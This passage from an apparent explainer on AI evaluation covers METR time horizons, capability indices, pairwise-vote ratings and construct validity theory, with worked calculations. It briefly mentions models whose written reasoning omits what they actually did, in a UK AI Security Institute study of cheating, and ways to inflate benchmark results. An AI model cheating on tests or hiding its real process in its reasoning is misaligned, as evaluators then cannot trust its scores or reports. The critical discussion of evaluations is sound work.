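The last assumption is that the items are random draws from the tasks people care about. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for even some of their items. Adding thousands of bugs from SWE-bench's 12 projects would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the agent performs on other software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends diverse items partly because they reduce the influence of quirks that the items share. An evaluator who can add 500 bugs would therefore often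 do better to collect them from new projects, even if the agent's results vary more there and widen the interval.

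## Time horizons, capability indices and ratings

An average score gives a ten-minute task and a ten-hour task the same weight, and it allows a fair comparison only between models that took the same test. To summarize very different results in one number, evaluators often fit a curve instead. METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and chat leaderboard ratings all use the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to relate a model's chance of success to the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the task, test or opponent. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans, Epoch AI estimates it from the models' scores, and leaderboards use the opponent's strength.

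### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, rather than the ordinary average of 2.5. Where METR has no usable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR used such estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

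The agent attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. If t is the human time for the task and h is the model's 50% horizon,

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, lengthening a task from one minute to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from one hour to two.

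METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that each task gets a weight of 1/√(family size). A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To calculate the confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples the families, the tasks within them and the attempts, and refits the curve each time.

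### The 50% and 80% horizons

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Putting both figures into the formula gives β ≈ 0.585, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
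|---|---|
| 27 min | 80% |
| 1 h 12 min | 69% |
| 2 h 24 min | 60% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% |
| 9 h 38 min | 40% |

If the slope were twice as steep and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be 88 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how much a user can rely on them.

The fitted curve, taken literally, puts Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. It says measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could easily distort the result.

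Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers a simpler explanation of why longer tasks are harder, which is that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. Its estimated 80% horizon is only 27 minutes, so its success rate falls to 80% on much shorter tasks than a constant risk would predict.

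GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance of success on every task of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. One likely reason is that the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for an AI model.

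### Long tasks and human times

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the suite, METR has little data on the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR therefore calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The shortage of long tasks also contributed to the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The human times for long tasks are also less certain. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). Across the whole suite, METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

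These errors matter most for the strongest models. The longest recorded task times are likely to be too long, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if someone has overestimated it. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR treats that as a rough indication and can't rule out any correction between 0% and 60%.

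Leaving out people who failed has the opposite effect. If the slowest people give up, the average successful time understates how long the task takes. ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. This makes sense because an error that scales every human time by the same factor also scales every horizon by that factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

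### The March 2026 correction and other modelling choices

Until March 2026, METR's software penalized steep slopes, which made the fitted curves slightly too shallow. If a strong model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 8 hours with a slope of β = 1 but 9.3 hours with β = 0.9, because a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. If a weak model passes only 20% of two-minute tasks, its 50% point lies at shorter tasks, so the shallower slope reduces its horizon from 30 seconds to 26. Removing the penalty lowered METR's 50% horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

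A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even occasional failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, as would be expected from better results.

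METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two, mostly within METR's very wide confidence intervals. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on unseen task families.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. When METR used only its private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing a few public tasks in machine learning research. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

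Nguyen and Fithian question whether difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI models than a 2-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

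This changes the estimates most for GPT-4-era models. For the strongest models, the new curve is nearly the same as METR's. But there may be more flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where METR's suite had no tasks, so evaluators can't assume that each future doubling will represent the same amount of progress.

### What a 16-hour horizon means

A 16-hour time horizon describes how hard tasks are, measured by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. METR says that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) explains that the horizon refers to serial human labour, meaning work in which each step depends on earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would therefore still count as one-hour tasks.

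The human is also someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, so a programmer who already knows the code might finish a "16-hour" task much sooner. The estimate mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

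### Critics of the time horizon

*How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 forum post by shash42, points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The topics were public, so a developer could lengthen its model's time horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. The post also argues that the horizon might add little information beyond accuracy, since a model that passes more tasks will almost always get a longer horizon.

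Nguyen and Fithian's results partly support the second argument. They also estimated an ability score for each model, which they did not convert into human time. After simple rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's plot may therefore track general ability on its tasks well even where the times it gives are inaccurate.

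A member of METR's team explained the small number of tasks in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The team wanted a measure that people could interpret, even though they knew it used data inefficiently, and they made about as few tasks as would give acceptable error bars. That was reasonable for a first paper, but it became a problem once companies and governments began to compare individual models.

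*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Much of the width of these intervals comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models, so a paired comparison would probably separate them more clearly. It would not make the estimate of either model's horizon in hours more accurate.

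The objection that matters most to forecasters is that benchmarks overstate the length of real tasks that agents can complete. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

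These ratios are uncertain because the benchmark figure is extrapolated rather than measured by METR, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap is expected, since OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, and Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals. The choice of 80% also makes the results sound especially poor, as the 50% point in the same OpenAI data is not far below the two-to-four-hour range. But these factors are unlikely to fully explain a gap this large, and the gap is consistent with METR's finding about messy tasks.

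METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

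### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR needs a human time for every task. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does without one and estimates difficulty from the models' scores, so it can combine many existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. For model m on benchmark b,

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This formula comes from *item response theory*, the branch of educational testing that also supplied the capability formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, but here a whole benchmark takes the place of a single item. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small increase in ability takes a model from failing most items to passing most of them. The fitting procedure estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values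 that bring the expected scores close to the real ones.

An invented example shows how this handles missing results:

| | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 27% | Not tested |
| Model Y | Not tested | 73% | 27% |

Both models average 50% on the benchmarks they took. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every slope be 1. Since σ(−1) is 27% and σ(1) is 73%, X is one unit below the medium benchmark's difficulty and Y is one unit above it, so Y is two units better than X. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are about 5% for X on the hard benchmark and 95% for Y on the easy one.

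The two models must be linked by shared benchmarks, either directly or through a chain of other models. Without the medium benchmark, X and Y could not be compared. The method also assumes that results aren't missing for reasons related to the score. If a developer publishes results only for the benchmarks on which its model does unusually well, the model's ability estimate will be too high.

The data don't determine the scale. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. Multiplying them all by ten and dividing every slope by ten also changes nothing. Someone therefore has to fix two points, much as the Celsius scale originally used the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, this 20-point difference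 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among models METR had tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, 20 points correspond to four doublings, or a time horizon 16 times as long. Forecasters who apply the rule to models too strong for METR's suite are assuming that the relationship still holds.

The estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well. If the slope is 1, a model four units below a benchmark's difficulty should score 1.8%, and one five units below should score 0.7%. A few lucky or wrongly graded answers can therefore shift the estimated difficulty by a whole unit. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

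Summarizing each model with a single ability number also hides what the model is good at. A model that programs very well but knows little law may get the same index as one that knows law very well but can barely program, and the formula then predicts the same score for both on any given benchmark. How much this matters depends on how many separate abilities the benchmarks measure. Ho and colleagues checked that their rankings broadly matched users' experience, for example that GPT-5 ranked above the older o3. The match is reassuring, but almost any broad measure would pass the same check.

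Claims about the speed of progress also depend on the scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index as one piece of evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that this version had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the historical rate in one year.

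This assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Under the logistic formula, a one-point gain always multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. That is a sensible convention, but a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale more than others and change the 1.9 figure. Outsiders can't easily check the rest of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

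### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. It is a weighted average of scores on a chosen set of tests:

index = Σ (weight of test × score on test), with weights that add up to 1

Anyone who has the scores and weights can recompute the index, and adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. But scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in one version and 53 in a later one, so a chart that joined the two would appear to show a drop in ability when only the index had changed.

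Replacing one test can cause a drop of this size. If an index averages ten equally weighted tests, and its publisher replaces a test on which a model scores 95% with a harder one on which it scores 15%, the index falls by (95 − 15) / 10 = 8 points. In a fitted index such as Epoch's, the new test would get a high difficulty value, so a low score on it would be roughly in line with the formula's prediction, and the model's ability estimate might hardly change.

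A weighted average also requires a score for every model on every test, or a rule for filling the gaps. It suits an organisation that runs all the tests itself and wants to compare current models. A fitted index is better for comparing models released years apart, which rarely have many tests in common.

### Ratings from pairwise votes

Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous responses, has no answer key. The usual way to turn such votes into ratings is the *Bradley–Terry* formula, shown here on the scale familiar from chess:

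P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. This is the logistic curve again, with the opponent's rating in place of a task's difficulty. If A has a rating of 1,500 and B has 1,400, then A should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 64%

of their comparisons. The same formula gives these results for other gaps:

| Rating gap | Expected wins for the higher-rated model |
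|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

As with the ECI, only differences between ratings matter, and two models can be ranked even if voters have never compared them directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. But voters might prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its detail and C to A for its tone, and no set of ratings could reproduce all three preferences.

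Small rating gaps take many votes to establish. If one model is truly 10 points better than another, a 95% interval on its win rate becomes narrow enough to exclude 50% only after about 4,600 direct comparisons, ignoring ties. A developer can also benefit from chance by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 8 points too high on average.

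The votes measure which response people prefer, and people can't always tell which one is correct. Suppose that two models give equally accurate answers to 80% of requests, and that voters then choose on style, preferring A 60% of the time. On the other 20%, B is right and A is wrong, but voters notice the mistake only half the time and otherwise choose on style again. A's share of the votes is

0.80 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 54%

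So A gets a rating 28 points higher than B's, although it is never more accurate and is wrong on a fifth of the requests that B gets right. This is a fair result if the leaderboard is meant to show which model people enjoy using, but it would mislead someone deciding which model to trust with a medical question.

The mix of requests also affects the ratings. If most voters ask for things that two models both do well, the models will have similar ratings even if one is far better at hard problems. A leaderboard can publish separate ratings for mathematics or coding, though each is then based on fewer votes.

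Operators can partly correct for style by including the difference in length or formatting between the two responses as a term in the formula. The ratings then estimate how often each model would win if the responses were alike in those features. But a longer answer may win because it is more complete, so this correction can also remove credit that a model deserves.

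## What construct validity requires

A time horizon, an index value and a rating are all estimates of ability, but a logistic curve can fit scores from almost any set of tests. Fitting one to spelling test results would give every model an ability value. Calling that value "reasoning" would require a different kind of evidence, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what that evidence should be.

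According to the main American testing standards, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, validity depends on how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. A benchmark that is valid for choosing a coding assistant can therefore be invalid for deciding whether models can reason.

### Kinds of evidence

Bean and colleagues list the main kinds of validity evidence. For an imaginary benchmark of legal reasoning, they would answer these questions:

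| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Does it look like a test of legal reasoning? |
| Content | Do the items cover all the important parts of legal reasoning? |
| Ecological | Do the tasks resemble real legal work? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict how well models later do that work? |
| Convergent | Do models with high scores also do well on other tests of legal reasoning? |
| Discriminant | Are the scores unrelated to abilities that should be separate? |

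Face validity is the weakest of these. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, point out that a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of heat. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. They then found the readings more consistent than touch, and finally had a theory that explained why mercury expands.

### Predictions from a theory

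Cronbach and Meehl were writing about tests of qualities such as anxiety, which cannot be measured directly to check the test. In their example, test scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating. But if the researcher says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also hate to fail.

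Further results can help decide whether the score reflects anxiety or academic ambition. In the example, the score also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with students' career aims. A theory of anxiety would predict this pattern, while academic ambition should correlate with career aims.

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable behaviour a *nomological network*. A test gains support when its scores match the network's predictions, especially if those predictions concern very different kinds of behaviour. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Researchers who then change the theory need new data to test the revised version, because otherwise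 they could adjust it to fit any result.

The evidence usually supports a range instead of a yes or no. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, but scores on a creativity test correlate at 0.40 with scores on an arithmetic test. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two scores have in common, so at least

0.40² = 16%

of the reliable variation in the creativity test is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with creative problem-solving in a laboratory, then tentatively at least 0.60² = 36% of the variation is relevant. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%.

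### Interpretation and use

In *Validity*, Messick (1987) treats the different kinds of evidence as support for a single judgement about what a score means and whether a proposed use of it is justified. On this view, a test is never valid in itself, because a score's meaning also depends on who took the test and in what setting.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two main threats to the meaning of test scores. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the ability, as a coding benchmark does if none of its tasks involve reading someone else's design. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when something other than the ability affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when a correct answer is marked wrong because of its format, or too easy, as when a model reproduces a published fix from its training data.

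Deciding what is irrelevant can be difficult. Skill at explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is relevant to a test of the broader ability to use mathematics.

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) describes a procedure for making a score's intended meaning explicit. The evaluator writes down each inference that leads from the responses to the proposed interpretation and use, along with its assumptions, then checks whether the argument is coherent, complete and plausible. More ambitious claims need longer arguments.

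Messick also counts the social consequences of testing as part of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this mixes two incompatible concerns: whether a score means what people say it means, and whether they should use it for a given purpose. The objection seems right for benchmarks, because a score could measure hacking ability very accurately and still be a bad reason to release a model. But evaluators can keep the two questions apart within Kane's procedure by treating the decision as a separate inference with its own evidence.

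### An ability that causes the scores

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract.

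A correlation between test scores and an attribute can't establish that the test measures that attribute. Children with bigger feet tend to know more words because they tend to be older, but foot size doesn't measure vocabulary. Cronbach and Meehl could answer that a good theory also predicts that this correlation should largely disappear among children of the same age. Borsboom and colleagues would still want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

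### Does a puzzle benchmark measure reasoning?

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 85% of 500 logic puzzles, and says that the benchmark measures reasoning. The three accounts lead researchers to look for different evidence:

| Account | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Scores relate to other tests as a theory of reasoning predicts | Models that do well on the puzzles do no better at proofs or planning |
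| Messick and Kane | Every inference from the puzzle score to the stated meaning and use is plausible | Success on the puzzles doesn't carry over to the kind of reasoning the user needs |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Models have a reasoning ability, and differences in it cause differences in scores | Models find the answers by recall or from clues in the wording |

Suppose that, across 40 models, those with higher puzzle scores are also better at proofs and planning. Cronbach and Meehl would count this in favour of the claim. Borsboom and colleagues would not consider it enough, because models that have memorised more text might do better on all three tests. It would be more convincing if researchers disabled the part of a model that seems to carry out logical steps and found that puzzle scores fell while scores on something else, such as vocabulary, stayed the same.

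A law firm could not learn from either result whether the model can find contradictions in a contract. On Kane's account, if the firm intends to use the score to judge that ability, it needs evidence of how the model performs on contracts.

The accounts overlap more than the table shows. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching how people arrive at their answers, and Messick thinks studying those processes may provide the most illuminating evidence. With people, this can be as simple as asking them to think aloud. A language model's written reasoning is a less trustworthy record because it can leave out what the model actually did, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it studied cheating.

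### A validity argument for a coding benchmark

Kane's approach is easiest to see in a complete example. Suppose a model passes 80% of 500 bug-fixing tasks, and a company wants to let it change its payroll software without human review. The argument for doing so has four inferences:

| Inference | Claim | Assumption | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model correctly fixed 80% of the bugs in the test | The tests accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones | Some tests require a function name that the task never mentions, and others miss incomplete fixes |
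| Generalisation | It would fix about 80% of similar bugs | The 500 tasks are a large and fair sample of such bugs | They all come from a few well-known Python projects |
| Extrapolation | It would fix about 80% of the company's bugs | The company's bugs require the same skills to about the same degree | The company's code is private and older, and its bug reports are vague |
| Decision | The company should let it work without review | The good fixes are worth more than the harm from bad ones | One wrong payment may cost more than several good fixes save |

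Each inference needs different evidence. Checking the patches by hand would test the scoring, and new tasks from other projects would test the generalisation. To test the extrapolation, the company could give the model 50 old bugs from its own code and have its programmers review the results. More benchmark tasks of the same kind would not test the generalisation or the extrapolation.

Training a model on similar bugs undermines the extrapolation if it helps only on the benchmark, but supports it if the model gets better at fixing bugs everywhere. Cronbach and Meehl make the same distinction about coaching for school tests. A test can still be a good measure if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor one if only the scores improve.

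The decision can be wrong even if every earlier inference is right. Suppose each good fix saves the company $200 and each bad one costs it $1,000. Without review, the average result per bug is

0.80 × $200 − 0.20 × $1,000 = −$40

If a programmer can check each patch for $50 and catches every bad one, the result is

0.80 × $200 − $50 = $110

The same 80% score therefore supports using the model with review but not without it. The developer who published the score may have made no mistake, because a claim about similar bugs requires only the first two inferences.

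### What benchmark papers report

Few papers set out an argument this fully. Bean and colleagues reviewed what benchmark papers offer instead, starting with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini screened these and kept 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. To qualify, a paper had to introduce a new or substantially changed benchmark and report how language models performed on it.

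The automatic screening probably missed some relevant papers. On 50 papers that people had also labelled, it scored 84% on F1, a measure that accounts for both wrongly included and wrongly excluded papers. The review also covers only conference papers, not developers' private tests, which may be better or worse.

| What the papers contained | Share |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of papers |
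| A contested definition | 47.8% of the papers with a definition |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of papers |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% of papers |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% of papers |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% of papers |

The 47.8% is easy to misread as a share of all the papers. Only

0.782 × (1 − 0.478) ≈ 41%

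of the papers gave a definition that is widely agreed. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, because researchers disagree about what "reasoning" or "harmlessness" means and a paper has to choose something. Bean and colleagues recommend stating the choice and, where no consensus exists, also saying what doesn't count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. If the ability has several parts, they recommend measuring each part separately.

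The 53.4% includes papers that merely suggested their design reflected users' intentions better than earlier designs did, so it doesn't mean that about half of the benchmarks are valid. On Kane's account, such a suggestion would only weakly support one assumption in an argument.

The reviewers' own judgements were also uncertain, with an average kappa of only 0.52 on the papers that two of them coded. The version of kappa that Bean and colleagues used treats chance agreement as one divided by the number of options. For a yes-or-no question, 0.52 therefore corresponds to

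agreement = 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 76%

and for a question with four options it corresponds to 64%. The average covers 30 questions, some of which were surely easier than others, so it doesn't give the error in any one figure. But it is a good reason to read 53.4% as "about half".

### The case for a theory of model abilities

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers who claim to measure abilities such as reasoning should follow Cronbach and Meehl's approach to construct validity. People who hear that a model can reason will expect what they would expect of a person who can reason, such as a decent memory and the ability to work through a legal case. A puzzle score doesn't justify those expectations, so researchers need a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities, and evidence that models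 fit it.

Freiesleben rejects the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, beyond behaving as if it did. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers, to particular mechanisms inside models, but they have not done so for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben also objects that Messick and Kane say a lot about justifying inferences but little about what the construct is. Freiesleben acknowledges that Kane, too, accepts that theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network, so their disagreement is mostly about where to start.

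The proposal has four steps:

1. Choose a network. Freiesleben begins with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Check that the items are representative and new to the models, and that two independently built benchmarks of the same task give similar results.
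3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, and compare it with scores for other abilities. The example network predicts that reasoning will rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
4. If the results don't fit, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Borsboom doubts that a network can determine what a psychological term refers to, since few psychological terms have such precise relations to one another. Freiesleben replies that this may be a practical limit of research on people, who can't sit hundreds of tests, whereas researchers can easily run a model on many benchmarks. That would produce many more correlations, but Borsboom also objects that correlations of any size are not enough. Freiesleben concedes that they don't prove a causal link. They would still be a necessary sign of one, and would give some justification for using the word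 "reasoning" even if no such cause exists.

That seems a reasonable defence of cautious language, but it does not show that a network is required. A developer can avoid the problem by claiming only that its model solves 85% of a certain kind of puzzle. Freiesleben's argument applies to developers who want to claim more.

Psychologists rarely meet this standard themselves. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, writes that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are. This doesn't make the standard wrong, but it suggests that AI researchers can't simply borrow a finished method. Freiesleben's paper sets out the steps but doesn't apply them to real scores.

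### Whether human test theory fits language models

Many human exams measure something different when a model takes them, so a sceptic might say that all of these ideas assume a human test-taker. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't show how well it would handle larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Human exams also seldom include the same question in several wordings, though a small change in wording can change a model's answer.

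These examples count against reusing human tests on language models, but not against validity theory. Messick already says that the meaning of a score depends on who took the test, and that researchers have to check whether that meaning holds for a new group. Language models are an extreme case of a new group.

Theories of human ability are harder to apply to language models, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in software. According to Freiesleben, some studies suggest that language models do extremely well on reasoning but very badly on working memory. That combination would be a reason to distrust the tests if a person showed it, but it might be an accurate description of a model.

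Model size can also make separate abilities look related. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that statistical models from human testing often pick up a language model's size instead of a distinct ability. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so reasoning and emotional intelligence scores would probably rise together, contrary to the prediction in Freiesleben's example. Freiesleben says researchers should often suspect the benchmarks first when theory and results conflict, but that could be a mistake here, because two good benchmarks would correlate if larger models were better at both. Comparing models of similar size would be a fairer test of whether the abilities are separate.

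### Ranking and prediction without a named ability

Another sceptical reply is that a benchmark can be useful without measuring a named ability, and Cronbach and Meehl agree. In their example, an employer who doesn't care whether workers can arrange blocks might still use a block test if the scores predicted something the employer did care about. Similarly, if models that solve more puzzles also resolve more of a company's customer requests, the company can use a puzzle benchmark to choose between models without deciding whether the puzzles measure reasoning.

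Which errors matter also depends on how the score will be used. Messick notes that a heavy reading load spoils a test of subject knowledge, but not a prediction about a job that requires both knowledge and reading. Similarly, marks lost for a wrong answer format don't spoil a prediction of how a model will perform in software that needs that format.

Prediction still requires evidence, and the evidence covers only the conditions in which someone collected it. Suppose five models have these results:

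| Model | Puzzles solved | Customer requests resolved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 40% |
| D | 70% | 50% |
| E | 80% | 60% |

A sixth model solves 90% of the puzzles, so the company would expect it to resolve 70% of the requests, based on the earlier pattern. But if the model's developer trained it on thousands of similar puzzles, it might resolve only 30%. The company couldn't foresee this from the five earlier results, because none of those models had such training.

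A company can find out how well a new model handles its requests by trying the model on a few dozen of them. But a government that wants to know whether a model could help with a kind of cyberattack nobody has attempted has no past results to compare with the benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about counsellors, who often have to predict how a client will behave in a situation that no study has covered. They think such predictions have to rely on what researchers know about a general construct such as anxiety. By the same reasoning, the government has to ask what ability the benchmark measures.

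## Testing whether scores reflect the claimed capability

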